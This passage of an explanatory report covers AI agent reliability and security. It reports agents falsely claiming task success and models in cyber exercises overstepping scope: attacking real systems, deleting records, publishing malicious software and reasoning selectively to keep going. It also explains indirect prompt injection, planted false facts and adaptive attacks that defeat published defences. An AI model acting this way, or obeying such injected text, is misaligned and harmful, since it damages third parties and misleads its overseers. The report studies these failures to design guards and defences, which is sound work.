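The error then passes into the agent's report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined "false success", in which an agent says it has completed a task but the state of the system shows otherwise. Rates ranged from 13 to 89% across models. A second language model reviewing the record of the work often missed these false successes because it treated the agent's confident closing message as evidence of completion. In settings where an independent process could verify the agent's actions, the rate was 3%, compared with 44 to 52% elsewhere. The study had too few such settings to establish that verification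 caused the difference, but checking the agent's report against authoritative state is the obvious remedy.

### Anthropic's four evaluation incidents

The tests that went wrong at Anthropic were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts said that there was no internet access but never said which systems were in scope. The models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its released products. Seven runs, each with between 10 and 34 hours of active work, ended in attacks on real systems:

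| Model | How it described the systems it reached | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's live database |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped | Broke into an unrelated third party's system |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Real, but part of the exercise | Copied a real company's user data and deleted records |
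| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Took control of a third party's system and read one person's private information |

Anthropic thinks all 15 systems in the Mythos 5 case belonged to security firms that install new software to examine it. The model could not have known that only these firms would install the software.

Anthropic's first explanation, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), covered every incident except the one involving Opus 4.6, which the company had not yet found. It attributed the attacks mainly to mistaken belief. The models had been told they were offline, so they concluded, "arguably reasonably", that whatever they reached was simulated. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. This explanation already fitted Opus 4.7 poorly,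 because that model had recognised that its target was real and kept going.

On 9 September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment and took back part of the first. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now named two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified what they were doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

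Some of the evidence for bias comes from comparing the model's judgments during the incident with those of fresh copies. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool output from the incident in isolation and judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. For the internal research model, over the stretch in which it debated the question, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31%. The comparison somewhat overstates the bias, because the fresh copies had not read the operator's assurance that there was no internet.

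### What changed when researchers edited the evidence

Anthropic's researchers also reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts after changing the context. This separates a model's statements about its situation from its actions.

Adding signs of a real internet just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious software raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only a flat statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of reruns.

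Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of information because its mistake was about permission. It took some action against the real company in 69% of unedited reruns. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed this (67%), which makes sense for a model that already knew the company was real. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was just reading. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut the rate to zero. The model raised ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns.

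The internal research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, was partly luck. When researchers reran the model from the moment it recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never did so when they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and always did so when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real.

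The same model behaved much better when the researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then always gave up within four turns of finding its original target dead. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it running. Its situation resembles the case of the missing research file in FORGE-Bench, where agents broke a visible limit when the alternative was to report failure.

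Reminding the model to touch nothing outside the named systems helped only briefly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but in 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the decision. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it also contributed to the biased reading of evidence. The company found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents.

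### Replication in newer models

To measure how common the behaviour is, Anthropic built simulated capture-the-flag tasks that an agent could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

These rates probably overstate how often models would do this in an ordinary test, because another AI system ran the scenarios and tried to elicit bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often an impossible task and an unclear scope coincide in real use. Any simulation also carries some risk that the model will recognise it as one. In every harmful run, the model had concluded that at least part of its situation was fake, and in the replication it was right. The ranking is more informative than the absolute figures, since all the models faced the same kind of test.

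### Errors of information or errors of disposition?

Giving the models correct information is the remedy if they were only misinformed, but it will help only sometimes if they were inclined to continue regardless.

A wrong statement from the operator does justify some disbelief. Suppose it justifies odds of 1 to 1,000 that a system is real. Each independent piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by *L*, the number of times likelier that evidence is on the real internet than in a simulation:

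odds after *n* pieces = prior odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*ₙ

If every *L* is 3, seven pieces of evidence bring the odds that the system is real to about 2 to 1. But designers of these tests deliberately include realistic detail, as Anthropic pointed out in July, and a good simulation produces much the same evidence as a real system. Each *L* may then be close to 1, and a model could reasonably discount a genuine-looking website. While following its plan, however, Mythos 5 had many interactions with outside services that a capture-the-flag exercise would be unlikely to include, and it never systematically tested its assumption.

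The case that false information leads an agent over a boundary is strongest for Opus 4.7, which mostly stopped when it was told it had no permission. Even Mythos 5 gave up its original plan when the context was unambiguous.

The evidence that disposition matters is behaviour that information doesn't explain. Mythos 5 was about as likely to go ahead when it said that the target might be real as when it didn't. In the replication, models in the same kind of scenario caused severe harm at very different rates. Training also matters, since a version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic trained on more exercises in respecting boundaries scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, against 4.1 for the released model. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the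 live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access, so a false statement about being offline cannot explain those actions.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* combines the two readings: the model followed its instructions "on a false premise it defended against contrary evidence". This fits Mythos 5 well, since its error began with the false statement and lasted because of the model's disposition. It is harder to say whether Mythos 5 believed its own account. Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal activity found only weak signs of unspoken doubt, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The evaluation group METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

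An operator can prevent the harm without knowing whether the model is deceived, biased or indifferent, because a network that blocks outside connections blocks them in every case. The model's reasoning can't change that, whereas it led one of Anthropic's own monitors to conclude that nothing was real, so the monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

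The models were told "you have no internet access", and Anthropic believed this too, but nothing enforced it. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the first run would have exposed the error. Full isolation is also possible only when the job doesn't need the internet. In the UK test the model had access by design, so the limit would have had to specify which outside systems it could reach and what it could do to them.

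## Which checks stop an action that rests on a false belief?

When the backup agent wrongly believes that a newer copy exists, its call to `delete_backup` looks the same as a justified one, so a guard can catch the mistake only by using facts from outside the call. The designs below differ in which facts they use and how long before the action they read them.

### Checking the form of a call

The weakest check looks only at the form of a call. A schema for `delete_backup` might require a single argument, an eight-digit backup number, and the runtime rejects any call that doesn't fit. This catches slips such as a missing field, but not a well-formed call to delete the wrong backup. Verma (2026) makes this point in the title of a chapter in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, "Valid JSON Is Not a Correct Tool Call" (JSON is a common text format for tool calls).

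*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) distinguishes malformed calls, well-formed calls that cannot run, such as a request for a missing file, and calls that run but don't serve the task. In its experiment, strict schemas reduced malformed calls compared with a prose description of the same requirements, but did not reduce the calls that ran and were wrong. This is weak evidence, because the experiment used one tiny model that completed none of its tasks under any condition. But one would expect this result, since a schema contains no facts about the backups.

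A schema can still help by leaving out fields that the agent would fill in from its own beliefs. If `delete_backup` has no `owner_approved` argument, the runtime has to check for approval some other way.

### Requiring a read before a write

A somewhat stronger check rejects a change to any record that the agent has not read in the current session. An agent working from an old memory then has to fetch the record, which puts the current facts into its context. The check is easy to build because the runtime carries out all reads and can keep a list of them.

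Whether the agent acts on what it has read still depends on the model. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested this with simulated projects in which a user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, and mentions finished steps again. The agent had to carry out each step once, unless the user explicitly ordered it redone. The researchers varied how the project's current state reached the agent:

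| Ten-step projects completed without an error (Qwen3-235B) | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| Accurate checklist shown at every turn | 55% | 80% |
| Instruction for the current request, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% |
| The same instruction, and software refuses forbidden steps | 98% | 95% |

A forced read guarantees only that the right information is available, not that the agent will use it. In one run, the agent noted that a step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then repeated the step. Reasoning before each reply removed most of the difference between the methods, so a capable model gets more out of a forced read than these models did without reasoning.

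### Testing the rule against the live database

A guard can enforce a rule regardless of what the model believes only if it looks up the facts itself. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested this approach in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers under a written company policy. Some of the benchmark's tools allow actions that the policy forbids. For instance, the tool that cancels a booking may check that the booking exists but not whether the fare allows cancellation. Without any guard, 78% of the agent's failures left a wrong record in the database while no tool returned an error, so an operator reading the transcript would have found nothing unusual.

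The researchers added four gates, which are guards *g*(*u*, *x*, *s*) with the current database as the state. One gate blocks cancellations that the policy forbids, one checks baggage changes, one blocks changes to the number of passengers, and one requires a read before a write. When a gate rejects an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

Across 50 tasks with five runs each, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A replication with 15 new runs per task found almost the same result, a rise from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks in all five runs, up from 8%.

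The gates were far from equally good. The researchers compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution and counted a block as correct if the reference solution avoided that call too. Their audit covered the four gates and a fifth that they had considered and left out:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% |
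| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Basic economy (left out) | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |

The cancellation gate provided nearly all the benefit, and it was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate. The baggage gate blocked 40 legitimate changes while stopping two bad ones. A deterministic gate can be consistently wrong, so an operator needs to audit each gate separately before relying on it.

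In one task, the customer lies to the agent about the booking to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one of 16. The database held the facts that decide eligibility, so the cancellation gate did not have to detect the lie. But blocking a bad action doesn't complete the task. In another task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which didn't find a permitted alternative and failed all five runs.

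The study mainly used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. With GPT-5.2, the same gates raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that result comes from five runs per task with no replication, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. The gates blocked at least one call in 43 of the 250 GPT-5.2 runs, so the stronger model apparently still attempted forbidden changes. Some of those blocks may have been mistakes, since success fell on three tasks in which gates intervened.

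Zhang and colleagues separately built a gate from the same airline policy. It raised the success rate of Qwen3-235B from 39% to 54% but made no difference to the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted a forbidden change. How much a gate helps therefore depends on how often the model breaks the rule, which model size doesn't reliably predict. It also depends on how many of the rules the tools already enforce. Reddy and colleagues found no benefit from adding gates in τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the tools enforce many of them.

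The researchers wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same tasks, so the gates could perform worse on new tasks. They also didn't separate the effect of blocking a call from the effect of telling the agent why it was blocked.

### The gap between check and use

An airline gate first reads the database and then lets the tool change it. At a real airline, a colleague, a customer or another agent could alter the booking between those two steps. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. If *s*₁ is the state when the guard checks and *s*₂ the state when the tool writes, the guard fails whenever

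*g*(*u*, *x*, *s*₁) = allow and *g*(*u*, *x*, *s*₂) = reject

This can happen even when the belief is true at the time of the check. The newer backup existed when the guard ran.

Agents are prone to acting on outdated information because they read something, process it, perhaps wait for a person's approval, and only then act. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 ordinary office, banking and travel tasks and found that 56 included a step that relied on an earlier reading still being true. Combining pairs of these calls into single tools cut the average gap between reading and acting from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to run between the two calls. An accidental change is much less likely to occur during the shorter gap, but an attacker who can choose when to make a change may still succeed.

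*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for the commercial products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code in which an approval failed to cover what the product then did. In five of them, something had changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered the action, so acting sooner after approval would not have prevented the failure.

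Santos-Grueiro also tested how recent models behave when the facts change while they work. The prompt allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval, and the conditions under which the owner gave it, still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions:

| Runs that completed an unauthorised change | Agent not told | Agent notified | Agent could query the status |
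|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable 5's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. All three models followed the rule almost perfectly when they were notified of the change. The first column is not an entirely fair test, because in 22 of the 36 scenarios the agent's ordinary tools could not have revealed the change. In the other 14, GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight and Sonnet 5.5 in nine. A capable model will usually act correctly on a fact once it has it, but the operator can't count on the model to check again at the right moment.

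### Testing the rule in the same step as the write

To close the gap completely, the database has to test the condition and make the change as one indivisible, or atomic, operation. Most databases support this through conditional writes, such as "mark this order as refunded if it is not already refunded". Choosing which condition to test is harder.

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100, then waits for approval. If the limit drops to £90 in the meantime, the refund is still within it, but a drop to £50 would rule the refund out. Many systems give each record a version number that goes up with every change, and checking that number would treat both cases alike.

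*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) introduces a testbed, ShiftGuard, to measure how much this matters. It covers 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone a role. For each operation, ShiftGuard pairs changes that make the proposed action unsafe with similar changes that don't. It replays the same proposed actions on a PostgreSQL database under different guards.

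One operation promotes a snapshot of a data set, once the snapshot has passed validation. The agent reads that the snapshot has passed, that nobody has promoted it yet, that policy allows the promotion and that the record is at version 17. It proposes the promotion, and something changes before the write. Three guards could test for this:

- The **epoch guard** compares a counter that rises whenever anything in the system changes.
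- The **version guard** compares the version number of the snapshot's own record.
- The **predicate guard** tests the rule itself: the snapshot has passed validation, its data are intact, nobody has promoted it and policy allows the promotion.

| Change before the write | Epoch guard | Version guard | Predicate guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation (version 18) | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
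| An audit field changes (version 18) | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A monitoring note appears elsewhere (still version 17) | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Only the failed validation is a reason to stop the promotion. The other two changes don't make the snapshot any less fit for promotion, so a guard that stops because of them blocks a safe action.

Across the 16 operations, the results followed the same pattern:

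| | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | None | 54.5% |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | None | 54.5% |
| Epoch guard | None | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | None | 80% | 38.1% |
| Predicate guard | None | None | 74.4% |

The first and last columns are shares of all decisions, and the middle one is a share of the cases with a harmless change. The separate check did no better than no check at all because the researchers placed each change between the check and the write. When changes arrived at random times instead, a separate check let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, while writing without a check was unsafe in 66.0% of attempts under one of the heaviest loads. So rereading the facts just before a write removes nearly all the accidental risk. The atomic check is needed to remove the rest, and to stop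 attackers who can time a change to fall between the check and the write.

The predicate guard did not slow the median write, which took 0.19 milliseconds with the guard and 0.22 milliseconds with no check. Its main drawback is that somebody has to write out the rule for every operation, whereas a version guard needs no information about what the action is for.

Blocking a safe action also delays the work, because the agent has to start again and may find that the record has changed once more. In a simpler test by Lyu and colleagues, a policy of replanning after every version change discarded all 84,000 safe actions, which were repeats of six basic cases. If a guard keeps blocking legitimate work, its operator will be tempted to loosen it or switch it off.

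The explanation a guard gives for a refusal also affects whether the agent retries the action. In ShiftGuard, when the guard reported only that the version had changed and the models then reread an outdated copy of the data, they tried the unsafe action again in 48.2% of cases. When the refusal named the failed condition and its current value, they did so in 1.6%. The guard would have blocked these retries anyway, but a specific explanation can help the agent move on to something useful.

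### Where the version number comes from

The version guard compares a record's current version with the version the agent read earlier. The model can include that earlier version number in its call, or the runtime can record it when it serves the read. ShiftGuard tested both options on the same set of proposed actions. The guard let unsafe writes through in 4.9% of decisions when the model supplied the number, and in none when the runtime did.

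In the snapshot example, the model reads version 17 but puts 18 in its call. Before the write, the snapshot fails validation and its record moves to version 18. The guard compares 18 with 18, finds no difference and promotes a snapshot that has just failed. Phi-4-mini gave the wrong version number in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions ended in an unsafe write. The other two models, Qwen and Gemma, copied the number accurately, and at most 1.1% of their decisions ended in an unsafe write.

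These are small models, and a frontier model would probably copy a number correctly almost every time. But the runtime can record the number itself, and needlessly depending on the model for it is the same mistake as with the `owner_approved` field.

Zheng and colleagues also had the models state how confident they were in each action. This confidence distinguished safe actions from unsafe ones about as well as chance, scoring between 0.40 and 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination. The models reported high confidence in nearly every action, understandably, because nothing in their context indicated that the facts had changed. An operator therefore can't replace the guard with a rule such as "act only when the model is at least 95% sure".

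### Deleting a backup safely

For the backup agent, the deletion becomes a conditional write:

```
delete backup b
  if  a newer, verified backup of the same data exists
  and an unused approval from the owner names b
```

If a colleague comments on the old backup while the agent is working, the deletion still goes ahead, although a version guard would have blocked it. If the newer backup fails verification in the meantime, the condition is false and the old copy stays.

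The first condition complicates the check because it concerns a different record from the one the agent wants to delete. Suppose a nightly clean-up job is removing Tuesday's backup while the agent prepares to delete Monday's. The agent's check still finds Tuesday's copy because the clean-up has not finished, so the agent deletes Monday's and both backups are lost.

ShiftGuard includes a similar case, in which an agent may delete a file only if nothing else refers to it. Adding that condition to the delete statement worked when the new reference was already in the database. When another process was adding the reference at the same moment, the agent still deleted the file in all 100 trials, leaving the reference pointing at nothing. The fix was to make both processes lock the same record first, so that one waits for the other, and to test the condition only after obtaining the lock. This prevented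 every unsafe deletion and added about 0.2 milliseconds. The backup agent and the clean-up job could likewise both lock the data set's record before deleting any copy of it.

If the approval is stored in a separate system, a version guard on the backup won't detect that the owner has withdrawn it, because the backup itself hasn't changed. In ShiftGuard, checking permission with a separate service just before the write still led to unsafe writes in 9.1% of decisions, all in cases where the permission ended between the check and the write.

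Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation for this situation. The approvals system checks that the approval is still valid and issues a permit that names the exact deletion, works once and soon expires. The storage system deletes the backup and uses up the permit in a single step. If the owner withdraws approval after the permit is issued, the deletion may still go ahead, but only until the permit expires.

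In a related test with coding agents, the owner silently withdrew approval to publish a bug fix. In twelve runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a final check that covered only the state of the code let all twelve fixes go into production. In twelve matching runs, a check that included the approval let none through, and in eleven of them the agent published to a staging area instead, where it had separate permission to publish.

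### Rules about the order of calls

Some rules depend on what the agent has already done. For example, a shop may require its agent to confirm a customer's identity before opening an order, but the order doesn't show whether the agent has done so in this conversation.

Agent-C, described by Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, is a system for such rules. Developers write them in a small language with terms such as Before, After and Seq (for a required sequence). In simplified form, the identity rule looks like this:

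```
before( open_order(o),
        find_customer(email) returned the owner of o )
```

The rule requires that a call to `find_customer` has succeeded and that the customer it found owns the order the agent is now trying to open. Agent-C keeps a log of all calls and their results. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to a copy of the log and uses a solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all be true together, to check whether the rules can still hold. If they can't, the model has to propose something else. Agent-C can have an open-weight model regenerate only the part of the call that broke the rules, but it has to request a whole new call from a commercial model.

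The rules can also refer to current facts. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, which the shop's policy forbade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund even though the policy was in its prompt. Agent-C compared the requested account with the payment method on record and rejected the call.

Across ordinary tasks and tasks with a malicious customer, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the policy from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The perfect scores follow from the design, which never executes a call that breaks an encoded rule, so the gains in task completion are more informative. On ordinary retail tasks, the share completed within the policy rose from 76.5% to 80.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 71.0% to 73.6% for GPT-5. With the open model Qwen3-32B, the checks increased the average time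 for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the data its rules refer to, so it doesn't prevent that data from changing between the check and the action. In a shared database, an operator would have to combine it with conditional writes.

Some policies require the customer's explicit consent before the agent acts. In the paper, the agent records this consent in the log by calling a tool named `action_confirmed`. But an agent that has misread the conversation could record consent that the customer never gave. A confirmation button that only the customer can press would provide better evidence.

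Rules about what must happen later are harder to enforce than rules about what must have happened already. Agent-C can refuse to open an order until the agent has identified the customer. If a rule requires the agent to close a file after opening it, Agent-C can report an error when the session ends with it still open, but can't make the model close the file.

### Rules that recorded facts cannot decide

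All these guards need a rule that software can check against recorded facts, such as "Delete only what the owner has approved." Software can apply "Don't delete anything the team might still need" only if somebody keeps a list of what the team needs.

Enforcing a model's judgement in place of missing facts can make an agent perform worse. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a benchmark in which the agent has to recognise from ordinary text when to do something it was asked to do earlier. Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.63 with only the conversation and 0.72 when it could also see a record of its outstanding tasks. When software enforced a model's judgement about which tasks were due, the score fell to 0.55. The software refused about 22 of the agent's choices per run, and 17 of those choices were correct.

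A guard can also apply a good rule to false information. In the project simulation, the researchers introduced errors into the records their gate relied on. An average of 0.8 errors per project reduced the success rate from 98% to 72%, and an average of 1.9 reduced it to 41%. When the gate wrongly recorded a step as done, the agent could not get that step carried out.

The rule itself may be incomplete. ShiftGuard included five hazards that its declared rules did not mention:

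- Something starts to refer to a file just before the agent deletes it.
- The approval for a new role expires.
- Somebody promotes a newer snapshot first.
- Another process is already replacing the same credential.
- The quota for extra computing capacity runs out.

The predicate guard allowed the unsafe action in every trial of all five cases. The version and epoch guards, which are cruder, blocked it in three, because in those cases the change affected the record they monitored. The new reference and the exhausted quota were in other tables, and all three guards missed them.

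The choice between guards therefore depends on how much harm a wrong refusal does. For a frequent action with a well-understood rule, the predicate guard prevents the known errors without obstructing the work. For a rare, irreversible action, it makes sense to require an unchanged version as well, because an unexpected change might matter for a reason the rule's author did not foresee. Deleting a backup is one such action, and refusing it by mistake only means storing the backup for another day.

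## How do attackers use tool outputs, and how often do they still succeed?

An attacker can give an agent false beliefs or instructions by writing something the agent will read. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it works because the agent has permissions that the attacker lacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email containing hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as if the user had requested it. The attacker only needs to know the mailbox's address.

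### One stream of text

The same weakness appeared earlier in SQL injection, where someone types a fragment of a database command into a web form, and a careless program pastes it into its own command and runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the input arrives, so the database treats the input only as a value. Narisetty and colleagues explain that this works because SQL has a grammar, which lets a parser tell commands from data. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear in the context. According to measurements that Narisetty and colleagues cite, neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably makes models keep instructions and data apart.

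Attackers can therefore use any text that an outsider can influence. Web pages, emails, shared files and support tickets are the obvious examples. Tool descriptions are easier to overlook, but they are part of the prompt, so whoever runs an outside tool server writes text that the model reads before its first action. Attackers can also use stored memory, since an agent that copies an instruction from a web page into its notes may later read it as if it were its own. Even the user's message is not entirely safe, because users paste in text that other people wrote.

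### Planted facts need no command

If a file that the backup agent reads contains a command to delete the payroll backups, that command is a planted instruction. A false note that the owner approved the deletion is a planted fact. The note contains no command, but the agent applies its own rules to the false fact and concludes that the deletion is allowed.

Defences against planted instructions do little against planted false information. A filter that looks for commands in incoming text won't find any in a false statement. A model that has learned to ignore instructions in tool outputs is still supposed to use the facts in them. Even perfect separation of instructions from data wouldn't help, just as a parameterised query stops a database from executing an address as code but doesn't make the address correct.

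Attacks often combine injected instructions with false claims. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that automated attack tools keep returning to the false claim that the user's task is already finished. But laboratories mostly measure whether a model follows an injected instruction, so their success rates are poor evidence of how often attacks that rely on false claims alone succeed. Resistance to injected instructions and resistance to false claims may not improve together. Fable 5.1 is Anthropic's most robust model so far on the main benchmark for injected instructions, yet Anthropic's behavioural audit found that the same underlying model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. The audit did not look specifically at tool outputs, so this is only weak evidence.

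### The defences of 2025

The first defences tried to solve the problem inside the model or at its input. Some trained the model to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, and both above anything in a tool's output. StruQ and SecAlign fine-tune models to ignore instructions in the data. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Filters such as PromptGuard and Model Armor use a separate classifier to catch malicious text.

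The developers of many of these defences reported almost no successful attacks, but they had tested them on fixed sets of attacks written before the defence existed. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues let attackers study each of twelve published defences and adapt to it. More than 90% of attacks then succeeded against most of the twelve. Narisetty and colleagues summarise the success rates as more than 95% against spotlighting and sandwiching, more than 90% against PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 100% for human attackers.

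A detector called Attention Tracker separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks, but on a different benchmark it missed 69% of attacks. After a trivial change to the attack text, it missed all of them. A filter of this kind has the same basic problem as the model it protects, because it also has to interpret text the attacker wrote.

### Training against an attacker that learns

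Since then, laboratories have put much more effort into attackers that adapt. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and trains its models to resist the attacks it finds. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks hidden in emails, web pages and other tool content succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time, compared with about 0.05% for direct attempts by a user to override the model's instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a lower rate for hidden attacks, 0.21%. GPT-Red supplied the attacks for both training and this test, so the figure doesn't show how well Astra resists a different attacker.

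Training on more attacks does not always make an agent more resistant. Zorz describes a study in which researchers retrained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 7,132 working attacks found by one automated tool, and another copy on 4,282 found by a second tool. Against new attacks on 40 known weak spots, the first copy failed in up to 19 cases and the second in up to 11. The researchers attribute this partly to repetition, since a tool that finds a working trick tends to reword it thousands of times. They then built a system that rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded against up to 10% of the weak spots.

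Some agents trained to resist attacks learn to give up whenever data looks suspicious, which stops the attack but also leaves the user's task unfinished. The new system avoided this, and its agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original model.

Laboratories have also improved the filters. Anthropic's products run probes that inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. A stricter setting called auto mode adds a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. In web browser tests reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards, 6.5% with the safeguards then in use and none with an updated set. Anthropic developed the updated set in response to these failures and tested it on the same 129 scenarios, so the last result probably overstates its protection slightly.

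Other work, including CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, leaves the model unchanged and restricts what a hijacked agent can do.

### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. In three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models of the time. Each participant wrote text for one fixed place, such as the body of an email or a comment in some code, and tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to give no sign of that action. For example, a fake marketing email might get an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise ordinary summary, so that the user misses the deadline.

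Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers rarely know so much, but they may be more skilled or patient than the average participant. A small group of skilled participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes, so the results are not an upper bound for a determined attacker.

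### Current rates on the Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan collects attacks from its competitions that work on several models and replays them against new ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, covers 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded at least once in 2.0% of cases. By September, the version of the benchmark that Anthropic reported had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks:

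| Attack success rate | July, 1 attempt | July, 15 attempts | September, 1 attempt | September, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | – | 27.0% |

Opus 5's rate for 15 attempts more than doubled between July and September, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose by a third, most likely because of the new attacks. The comparison between companies is only approximate because Anthropic's models ran without the filters designed for prompt injection, while the others may have had some. All the figures predate the upgrade described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

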